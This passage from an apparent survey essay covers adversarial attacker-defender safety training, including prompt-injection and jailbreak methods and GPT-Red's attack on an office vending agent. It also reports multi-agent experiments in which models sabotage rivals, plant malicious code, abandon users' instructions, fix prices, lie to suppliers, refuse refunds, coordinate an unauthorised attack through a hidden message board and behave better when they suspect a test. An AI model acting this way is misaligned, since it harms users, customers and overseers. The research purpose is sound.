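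SCOPE's results conflict more directly with the idea that filtering is enough. Without its checks on tasks, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 fell to 37.4, just below its untrained score of 37.7. With the checks but no penalty for long answers, it fell further, to 32.8, because the judge tends to score longer answers higher and the solver wrote more and more. The reward for answers caused that collapse. Checking answers by running a program doesn't reward length, which may be why Pu and colleagues didn't see the same collapse.

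The two reruns of R-Zero also seem to disagree about whether the questions were too easy or too hard. Dineen and colleagues found them too easy, based on how often the solver agreed with itself. Fan and colleagues checked the solver's answers against those of a stronger model and found only about 44% were right. Both could be correct, since a solver that keeps giving the same wrong answers would produce both results, although the two set-ups weren't identical.

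Researchers disagree most sharply about whether the proposer should keep learning. DARC does well with a frozen proposer. But when Kwan and colleagues froze SCOPE's proposer after the first iteration, the solver gained only 0.8 points over the next two iterations, compared with 3.4 when both kept learning. The solver's average grade on the frozen proposer's tasks rose to 0.71, so the tasks had become too easy. Bailey and colleagues also got worse results with a frozen proposer, because the solver soon exhausted the problems the proposer could write.

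DARC's proposer had learned three levels of difficulty before it was frozen, so its questions could still get harder for a while. SCOPE's proposer had learned only the level that suited an early solver. That would explain why freezing the proposer worked in DARC but not in SCOPE, but it also suggests that DARC's solver will eventually find even the hardest level too easy.

Whether the proposer keeps learning depends in turn on how the solver learns. Bailey and colleagues tried a common training method that made the solver's answers nearly identical from one attempt to the next. The solver then solved each problem either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, and it stopped learning too.

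## Attackers and defenders trained against each other

Proposers that write mathematics and programming problems usually get no reward when the solver always fails. In safety training, by contrast, researchers reward an attacker model for making a defender model fail, and reward the defender for resisting. The defender can then practise on every weakness the attacker finds.

This work grew out of red teaming, which, according to OpenAI's *Red teaming*, uses adversarial test cases to uncover unsafe or insecure behaviour before release. Red-teamers try to jailbreak models and, increasingly, to attack them through prompt injection, using untrusted text designed to override the instructions a model should follow. In a direct injection, the user enters text in a chat that conflicts with higher-priority instructions, such as the developer's. In an indirect injection, an agent comes across the text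 while working, for example in an email or on a web page. An agent summarising a page might find an instruction there to upload the user's files.

Researchers have usually trained attackers and defenders in turns. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming*, applied automated attackers to both jailbreaks and indirect injections. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in a browser agent so that the company could patch them. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, argue that taking turns leaves each side practising against an outdated opponent, so they train both at once.

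### Why the defender must also be useful

In Self-RedTeam, one language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request without changing its intent, disguising a harmful request or making a harmless one look suspicious. The defender then responds, and a separate model judges the exchange. The defender's reward has two terms, each of size 1: one for avoiding harm and one for refusing only when it should.

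| Request | Defender's response | Harm term | Refusal term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmful | Gives a harmless answer | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Gives the harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Answers | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The attacker earns the opposite of each term, plus a reward for preserving the intent of the original request. If the defender's reward had only the harm term, or if every request were harmful, a defender could earn the maximum by refusing everything. Half the requests in Self-RedTeam are harmless, so refusing everything earns an average of 1 per request, while refusing only the harmful requests and answering the rest earns 2.

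Liu and colleagues also prove that at a Nash equilibrium of a simplified game, the defender responds safely to every prompt, as judged by the reward model. In this game, the defender scores 0 for refusing and less than 0 for an unsafe response. It can always refuse, so its equilibrium score can't be below 0. If some prompt produced an unsafe response, the attacker would gain by switching to it, so the game wouldn't be at equilibrium.

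However, a defender that refuses everything can also be at equilibrium. If the attacker sends only requests for which refusal is the best answer, neither side gains by changing. The proof therefore guarantees that a defender at equilibrium is safe, but not that it is useful, and training may never reach an equilibrium.

A defender that avoids unnecessary refusals can still get worse at conversation. On a test that compares a model's answers with GPT-4o's, self-play lowered the win rate of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding ordinary examples of good answers to the training raised it to 38.1%.

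Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that the game between attacker and defender shouldn't be zero-sum. If the attacker earned the opposite of the defender's reward, it could win by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good way to decline. In their system, AdvGame, the attacker succeeds when the defender complies with a harmful request or declines a harmless one, so it has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

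### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an attacker trained mainly to find prompt injections. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, report that its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5-series model, making it the largest documented safety training run. The attacker started from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and trained against a varied set of the company's earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5. These defenders learned at the same time.

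Each round of self-play has seven steps:

1. The system chooses a task, such as reading email or editing code, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It chooses a place for the attack, usually the output of one tool, and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking simulated private data.
3. The attacker writes an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version. The system discards the trial runs.
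4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and the attacker earns nothing for it.
5. The system inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from there.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieved its goal, and the defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Because the system checks the two outcomes separately, both sides can do badly in the same round, for example when the defender ignores the attack but also fails the task. The checks in the fourth step limit the attacker to what an outsider could realistically control. It may change a search result, but not the user's instructions or how the search tool works. Even so, some attackers in related runs won by exploiting the grader, making requests for which a reasonable answer would count as breaking an ambiguously worded rule. Proposers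 that write ambiguous problems can cause similar trouble.

To keep training stable, Wallace and colleagues started both sides from strong reasoning models and also trained the attacker on ordinary tasks so that it would keep its other abilities. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attacks, since nothing in training pushed it to find others once one kind worked. Adding defenders that were robust to different attacks forced it to find each one's weakness, much as a varied league did in StarCraft. In a test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one didn't always work on the other eight.

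The researchers studied how the arms race developed in smaller runs that used only direct injections. The attacker was a model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, and the defender was a smaller GPT-5-series model. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and fell when the defender learned to resist that strategy. The attacker started with simple attempts to override instructions and later used more elaborate attacks, such as text that imitates the defender's reasoning.

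A success rate that rises and falls could also mean that the two sides are repeating old strategies. To find out, Wallace and colleagues tested attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages, as Cliff and Miller had proposed. Later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones against defenders from every stage. The defenders also became steadily more resistant to attacks they hadn't trained against. This is good evidence of escalation in the smaller runs, though it doesn't show how long escalation would continue.

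### Learning attackers and frozen ones

In the same runs, Wallace and colleagues compared the learning attacker with two frozen ones. One wrote attacks when prompted, while the other could also test its attacks on the defender and revise them. The defender that trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most resistant to direct injections it hadn't trained on.

Two other studies made similar comparisons. Liu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model either through self-play or on a fixed set of attacks, adding ordinary conversation examples in both cases. Paulus and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 defender against either a frozen attacker that had learned only to write in the right format or one that kept learning to find weaknesses. The table shows how often jailbreaks from four standard collections succeeded after training,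 so lower is better.

| Test collection | Self-RedTeam, fixed attacks | Self-RedTeam, self-play | AdvGame, frozen attacker | AdvGame, learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 8.4% | 6.4% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 50.5% | 37.2% | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| DAN | 10.4% | 10.6% | 15.0% | 10.3% |
| WildGuardTest | 12.2% | 8.0% | not reported | not reported |

Training against a learning opponent usually helped, but the benefit varied widely. In both studies, the difference was largest on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the plain requests that the attackers rewrote, so this result may overstate the benefit for unfamiliar requests. In Self-RedTeam, self-play had no advantage on DAN unless the researchers left out the conversation examples. Without those examples, attacks succeeded 4.0% of the time after self-play and 12.2% after training on fixed attacks.

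Freezing the defender also limits what the attacker learns. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, whereas in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Wallace and colleagues similarly found that attackers trained against a fixed defender became good at beating it but did worse against others.

### One model or two

Self-RedTeam uses the same weights for attacker and defender, so it needs no extra memory for a second model. Paulus and colleagues argue that the two should be separate models, because a model that can write effective attacks when prompted is already unsafe as a defender, and because what it learns in one role can interfere with the other. For example, the attacker may start refusing to attack. OpenAI also keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases.

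In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) also trained two separate models, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, a model makes several attempts at the same task, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Paulus and colleagues had tried a version of AdvGame with GRPO and found it unstable. 14.9% of HarmBench attacks succeeded against its defender, compared with 4.7% for their main method, though they said better settings might help.

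AdvGRPO, a system from Microsoft researchers, trains the attacker for ten steps while the defender stays fixed, then does the reverse. On harmful requests, the defender earns $1 - A$, where $A$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how fully its response satisfies the attacker's goal. On harmless requests, it earns a score for helpfulness. Training was stable, and the defender stayed helpful throughout.

The attacker had to train alone first. When both sides started from scratch, the defender soon dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. This is another case of disengagement, since the success score gives GRPO nothing to reinforce when every attack in a group fails completely. Without the attacker's early training, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 32.1% of the time on average, compared with 21.8% with it, although results varied widely across three runs.

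Being willing to attack didn't make a model good at it either. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter model from which researchers had removed the safety training, and it achieved 25.5% of the HarmBench goals against GPT-4.1 in a single message. A model of the same size that had learned to attack achieved 79.5%.

All three systems trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues took the results for the other two systems from Paulus and colleagues, but the two teams got very different scores for the untrained model, so the table gives both starting points. The last column shows how often the defender answered harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so higher is better there.

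| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained (Paulus) | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 38.6% | 82.4% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 22.0% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 81.2% |
| Untrained (Bullwinkel) | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 7-billion attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% |
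| AdvGRPO, 14-billion attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 93.6% |

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that their AdvGRPO defenders answer more harmless requests than defenders from AdvGame and Self-RedTeam. The gap probably comes from differences in testing, since training changed each system's score by no more than about two points. The safety results are clearer. AdvGame resisted far more attacks than Self-RedTeam in the same tests, and AdvGRPO's defender was safer when it trained against the larger attacker.

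These results don't show that using two models made AdvGame better, because the systems also differ in other ways. AdvGame's judge compares two responses instead of scoring each one. AdvGame also generates its practice games with a moving average of recent versions of each model, which smooths out sudden changes. Without this averaging, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks rose from 8.5% to 49.5%, a far larger effect than freezing the attacker had.

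### Attacks that training never produced

Paulus and colleagues tested their defenders against three outside attack methods that adapt to the target model. Two of them write readable prompts, and AdvGame reduced their success rates from 45.0% to 7.2% and from 48.8% to 10.0%. The third searches for effective strings of text that may make no sense to a person, and its success rate fell only from 61.6% to 25.3%. AdvGame's attacker writes only natural language, so its defender never trained against such strings. Self-RedTeam did slightly better against the third method, at 23.4%, but much worse against the two that write readable prompts.

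Self-RedTeam trains on single messages, and attacks spread over a long conversation are another gap in its defense. When Liu and colleagues tested it with a method that plans an attack over several turns, training lowered the attack's success rate from 88% to 80% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 76% to 66% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Against the larger model, training roughly halved the success rate of a method that refines a single message.

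AdvGRPO's attacker increasingly relied on a few ways of framing its requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this may explain why their defender remained weak on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks in an unfamiliar style. They tried two methods to keep the attacker's wording varied, but neither produced a real variety of strategies. The proposers that reworded old mathematics problems showed the same lack of variety. The attacks still carried over well to other defenders. An attacker trained against GPT-4.1 succeeded in 82–93% of its attempts to break three models it had not been trained against.

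GPT-Red's skill also carried over to scenarios that differed from those in its training. Its developers recreated the scenarios of a 2025 prompt-injection competition and had it attack GPT-5.1 in them. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that the model succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Part of this advantage came from being able to test and revise attacks. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human red-teamers when it had to write a single attack, and did much better once it could try attacks on the defender. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

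GPT-Red also attacked a working AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red had already finished its own training, so GPT-5.6 learned from a very strong attacker that was no longer changing. To test whether its resistance extended to harder attacks, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. OpenAI also left some datasets and all agentic coding tasks out of the training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. On a separate set of attacks that imitate the defender's reasoning, resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1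 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals that could explain the improvement.

Attacks succeeded much more often when they came through something the agent was reading. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports figures OpenAI published in August. GPT-Red's attacks on the main version, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in about 0.05% of direct attempts but 3.77% of indirect ones. If attempts were independent, an attacker making 20 indirect attempts would have a 54% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 1% for direct ones. Real attempts aren't independent, since some situations are easier to exploit than others, but a low success rate per attempt still gives limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

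GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for the 2025 competition, although the grader wrongly marked one as successful. Those attacks were written before GPT-5.6 existed, and defending against fixed attacks was the easy part in Go as well. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it had checked this with its latest automated attackers. The closest equivalent to the test that defeated the Go programs would be to train a new attacker specifically to beat a finished, frozen defender.

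## Competition among language-model agents in shared environments

OpenAI deliberately set GPT-Red against defender models and trained both sides on the results. Language-model agents also meet rivals that nobody chose as training partners, for example when several people send agents to work on the same code. These agents can adapt to one another in two ways, one much faster than the other.

The model's weights stay fixed during an episode, which is a single run of a task. The agent still adapts by reading what the others did, taking notes and changing its plans, but it loses these adaptations when the episode ends unless its notes are saved. Training a new version of the model takes the developer much longer and affects how the model behaves in every later episode.

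An arms race can easily develop within an episode because each agent can respond to a rival's move in minutes. Rivals affect the next version of an agent less directly, and only if the developer trains it against them or changes the training after seeing how the last version behaved.

### Three agents and one codebase

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment inspired by something the company had seen in real use of its Claude models. Three copies of one model each had to port the same Python program to a different target language, and at first none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

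Only one language could win, so each agent got in the way of the other two by doing its own job. All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them deliberately. The conflict worsened when agents protected their own work, because this blocked the others and must have looked to them like an attack. Eventually the agents locked one another out, automatically shut down one another's programs, and planted malicious code disguised as someone else's.

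As in hide-and-seek, the agents kept responding to one another's moves, but these conflicts escalated within hours and without further training. The agents started with knowledge of how computers work and could reason about what a rival would try next.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. An episode ended by force if one agent shut out the other two, by passivity if all but one refused to go on, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The rest never settled. With Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

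Agents reached truces when they realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. In many of these episodes, they apologised in writing, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

Despite the 98%, Mythos 5 still used sabotage in some episodes, where one copy locked the others out, then reversed this and negotiated. Anthropic suspects that the older models escalated because they didn't consider what the others wanted or how they would react. That seems plausible, but the models differ in many other ways too.

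The agents in each episode were also copies of one another, which may make agreement easier. The self-play drivers described earlier did best among partners like those they had trained with, and something similar could be true here. We can't tell from these results whether Mythos 5 would reach a truce with Opus 4.6, or with another company's agent.

Several groups of Mythos 5 agents decided which programming language to use by holding a tournament that compared how well the application performed in each one. In one tournament, the agent working in Rust looked for a measure that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust. The agents working in Go and TypeScript lost and gave way. The dispute ended peacefully, but two of the three agents abandoned their users' instructions to follow a rule the agents had made up themselves.

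Agents can also escalate without attacking anyone. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. This is a tragedy of the commons, except that the agents used up the shared capacity just by requesting it.

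### Rivals that agree

The three agents in the codebase couldn't all succeed, but sellers in a market can all earn more if they all raise their prices. Competing sellers may therefore end up colluding at their customers' expense. In a two-player zero-sum game such as Go, the players can't both gain from colluding.

Anthropic tested competition among language-model agents with a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers offer the same product and compete on price. If buyers always choose the cheapest offer, each seller gains by slightly undercutting the others, and the price should fall close to cost.

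Repeating the game changes the incentives. Suppose $n$ sellers agree on a price at which they earn a total of $\pi$ per round. A seller that keeps to the agreement earns $\pi/n$. One that charges a penny less earns nearly $\pi$, but only once if the others respond by selling at cost from then on. If the game continues after each round with probability $\delta$, keeping the agreement is worth $(\pi/n)/(1-\delta)$, so it pays when

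$$\delta \ge 1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

With three sellers, $\delta$ must be at least 0.67, and with eight it must be at least 0.875. An agreement is harder to maintain with more sellers because each has a smaller share to lose.

In Anthropic's game, three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not communicate directly, they matched one another's prices to the penny on a public list, which Anthropic also counts as collusion.

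The evidence for collusion is how far the price stays above cost, not matching prices alone, since sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price if they competed hard. But the public price list shows how agents could collude without talking. If everyone can see a price cut and match it immediately, a seller gains little by making one.

Using copies of one model may have made agreement easier here as well. Anthropic found that its agents often make the same choice in the same situation. In one early experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code the same name. But this similarity doesn't always help them cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players do well if both cooperate but each can gain by cheating, the agents adopted the same strategy and all cheated at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

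### Vending machines on the same street

Models from different companies collude too, and the clearest examples come from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models. Its Vending-Bench 2 gives a model $500, a simulated vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can write to and trade with one another. AI Engineer (2026) lists about 2,000 turns for each version, so models in Arena have plenty of time to react to rivals.

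In July 2026, Andon Labs published results for Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. According to *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), the models used human names and knew that their competitors were AI models, but not which ones. They could also complain to "management", which always replied that it might or might not act, but it never acted.

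All three agents bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. According to Reece (2026), who draws on TechCrunch's report, Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, then charged $2.14 after the others agreed.

If the three machines share customers equally, each earns 65 cents for every three bottles sold. A machine that takes all the customers at $2.14 earns $1.92 on those three bottles. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it lowered its own price to $2.14. Sol, which had broken the agreement first, then asked management to punish Opus 5 for breaking it. If the machines shared customers equally again, each would earn 64 cents per three bottles, one cent less than before. The price cuts had therefore done little for customers so far, since they were still paying 43% more than the wholesale price.

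Vending Times (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements during the tests, while Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Opus 5 also acted as a wholesaler and offered competitors discounts if they followed its retail prices. Trading gave Opus 5 a way to control a rival that it would not have had if the agents had run separate machines with separate suppliers.

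Earlier Claude models had behaved similarly. The table lists six models in order of release, from February to September 2026. The balances come from the single-player test, where the models had no competitors.

| Model | Price-fixing | Other conduct | Average solo balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Yes | Lied about refunds, used supplies to control a rival's prices | About $8,000 |
| Opus 4.7 | Yes | Much the same | $10,937 |
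| Opus 4.8 | Yes, less often | No deception or power-seeking found | Well below Opus 4.7 |
| Fable 5 | Yes | Lied to a supplier, planned to make a rival dependent | Below Opus 4.7 |
| Opus 5 | In all six Arena games | Lied to suppliers, ignored requests for refunds | $11,182 |
| Opus 5.5 | None | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds | $9,235 |

The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Futurism. The leaderboard for Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives error margins of $1,181 for Opus 4.7 and $2,094 for Opus 5, so the difference between the two models' results means little.

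The misconduct changes from version to version without steadily increasing or levelling off. It declines with Opus 4.8 and returns with Fable 5, and then Opus 5.5 stops fixing prices but still lies. If rivals were driving these changes, we might expect each version to counter the tactics that had beaten the previous one. Anthropic's training decisions are a more likely cause, and one of those decisions for Opus 4.8 is public.

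### The training that Opus 4.8 did without

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson reports that Anthropic attributed the lying and the cartels to training on business tasks and on resisting adversarial agents, which try to cheat or manipulate the model. Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. Anderson overstates the effect in writing that the behaviours then disappeared.

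Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports price-fixing but no deception or power-seeking. In one case, Opus 4.8 considered whether its plan was collusion, decided that the simulation allowed it, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also often threatened a price war against competitors that charged less than the agreed price, the same threat that holds a cartel together in the pricing game above.

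When Opus 4.8 turned down an unethical plan, it seemed to do so to avoid punishment. Older models such as Sonnet 4.5 more often gave ethical reasons. Over a long episode, an agent that behaves well only to avoid punishment may stop once it learns that nobody enforces the rules.

Opus 4.8 was also a worse shopkeeper than Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and it accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 had negotiated. In the Arena, Opus 4.8 lost to both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, partly because it kept charging more for Coke than its competitors after sales had stopped.

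This is roughly what one would expect, since a model that no longer practices against dishonest agents should become less dishonest but also less protected from the dishonesty of others. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, which reports on the model's tests, is consistent with this. It describes the model as somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic settings, for example against prompt injection, although the company's additional safeguards close the gap in practice.

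But Anthropic changed more than one thing between the two versions, and Andon Labs found another reason for some of the poor results. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7. This filled its context window, so it had to compress its history more than twice as often and probably lost more of it. At a lower setting, Opus 4.8 did much better, though still not as well as Opus 4.7.

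A clean test would compare two versions of the same model, trained with and without the component, against the same opponents. In the Arena, the opponents changed along with the model. Opus 4.8 faced GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, while Opus 5.5 faced GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. A model can't form a cartel alone, so a change in its collusion record may partly reflect the models it played with. In its 2026 write-up of the Opus 5.5 tests, Andon Labs reports that the model considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, which makes the model's clean record more convincing.

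Models also differ in whether they propose cartels or only join them. Across five Arena games in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Fable 5 was the only model to propose one. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, and GPT-5.5 never did. In a different set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Two models equally prone to collude would differ by that much about one time in ten, so the difference is suggestive but not conclusive. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, and a larger share of its emails concerned coordination.

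Misconduct returned in Fable 5 and Opus 5, perhaps because Anthropic brought back some of the old training or because other training had the same effect. The training component can't explain Opus 4.6's conduct unless that model had trained on something similar. The sequence is decent evidence that training can change how a model treats its competitors, but much weaker evidence that this component was responsible.

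### Does misconduct pay?

The drop in Opus 4.8's score could suggest that a model has to choose between honesty and success, but other results don't fit that idea:

- GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena without lying to suppliers or denying refunds, as Blockchain News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* reports.
- Fable 5 started all the cartels in its five games and still finished behind both competitors.
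- Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and won, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.
- GPT-6 Astra had the highest solo balance, $15,515, and Andon Labs never saw it lie.

GPT-6 Sol is a counterexample because it won three of its four Arena games and was also the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. Lying can clearly get a model a lower price in a single negotiation. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its current supplier charged $1.00 for sodas, when it was paying $1.35 and had asked for $1.00 without success. The new supplier matched the invented price. But these results provide no evidence that a model must lie to do well over a whole year.

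Opus 4.8 may simply have lost the ability to recognise cheats, which a model can have without cheating itself. Anthropic tested a similar skill in an agent that chose routes based on reports from four scouts. One scout sometimes lied, and the agent could catch it by comparing reports. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

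In another test, groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong one, and the decisive facts were split among individual members, so agents had to believe a colleague who contradicted the majority to do well. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models managed 17–36%. Anthropic concludes that making a model more sceptical in general would help with the liar but hurt in the group. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a model can improve at both at once.

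### Models that recognise the test

Some of these models identify their environment as a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip refunds because the customers weren't real. The problem had worsened by November 2026. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and remembered details from the benchmark's paper. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for an exam question. It also placed small orders, bargained weakly and finished twelfth.

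A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task designed to tempt them into taking a shortcut. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, but it suggests that later Claude versions may look more honest in tests partly because they recognise that they are being tested.

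Different tests of the same model can also give conflicting results. TechFeed notes that Anthropic's assessment had found Opus 5 the least deceptive of its recent models, days before Andon Labs published its results. Both findings could be right, because a model that is honest with a user may still deceive a competitor when its only goal is profit.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models compete outside a simulation by coming up with their own businesses and trying to make the most profit from real customers. The results so far are modest. A shop called Santa Picked Up had made four sales and lost $177, and one selling funeral programmes had made two and lost $503. Businesses this small probably don't put much competitive pressure on one another yet.

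### What other kinds of training may encourage

Anderson expects developers to train models in larger, more complicated groups, and suggests that each way of rewarding them will cause its own problems. Most of this is conjecture. The table separates Anderson's predictions from the evidence in the post.

| How training rewards the agents | What Anderson thinks it may encourage | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
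| For working together under a coordinating agent | Deferring to the group, collusion, messages that people can't easily read | One incident at OpenAI |
| By each agent's contribution to a shared task | Free-riding, false claims of credit, hiding work from teammates | None; a hypothetical example |
| For beating competitors | Conflict, exploitation, attempts to gain power over other agents | The Claude models in Vending-Bench Arena |

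In the OpenAI incident, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation used a hidden message board to coordinate an attack on another company, Hugging Face. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. OpenAI believes an important cause was training agents to work under a coordinator, which taught them to defer to other agents. Anderson points out that Anthropic's agents have also coordinated without permission, and wants to know whether they had similar training. If they hadn't, the tendency might come from reinforcement learning more generally, which Anderson would find more worrying.

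Anderson's evidence on competitive training is the same sequence of Claude versions, and the cause is just as uncertain. Anderson also suggests that an agent trained to resist manipulation by rivals might hold its current goal more firmly and so be harder for people to correct. The Arena results don't test this. The codebase experiment also makes the role of competitive training less clear, because the agents there came into conflict just by pursuing ordinary programming instructions too eagerly. Anderson thinks more aggressive reinforcement learning could produce such clashes even among agents that are supposed to cooperate.

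Anderson thinks adding another language model to watch for misconduct wouldn't solve these problems. As long as collusion or deception earns a high reward, training will reinforce any forms the monitor misses, and agents might even learn to collude in messages that look innocent.

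## Ways to steer competitive learning

Monitoring for misconduct doesn't change the competition, so agents keep learning whatever strategies win. Steering means influencing which strategies they learn. A developer can drop one kind of practice, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8, but other methods keep the competition and change which strategies it produces. Researchers have penalised agents for departing from human behaviour, built agents that anticipate how their rivals will learn, used a model to judge which challenges are worthwhile, and changed the rules the agents operate under.

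### Staying close to human behaviour

In a two-player zero-sum game, it hardly matters which equilibrium self-play finds, because each one is safe against any opponent. Other games can have several incompatible equilibria, such as everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right. An agent that has learned one may do badly among players who have learned another.

This problem is severe in Diplomacy. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, each trying to control most of its 34 supply centres, and all reveal their orders at once. One player's unit can support another player's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to guess one another's plans from past moves.

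*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, a program that learned by self-play without human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA averaged 78% against top human players after an adjustment for luck. In the seven-player game, where even play would give 14.3%, one DORA scored 11% against six copies of SearchBot, a program built on human games. But one SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six DORAs, and DORAs from two separate training runs scored 3–8% when one played six copies of the other. Each run had apparently learned conventions that players from outside the run did not share.

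One remedy is to train a policy to imitate people and then use it as an anchor. If action $a$ pays $u(a)$ and the anchor plays it with probability $\tau(a)$, the agent chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,u(a) - \lambda\,D(\pi\,\|\,\tau),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is $\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}$.

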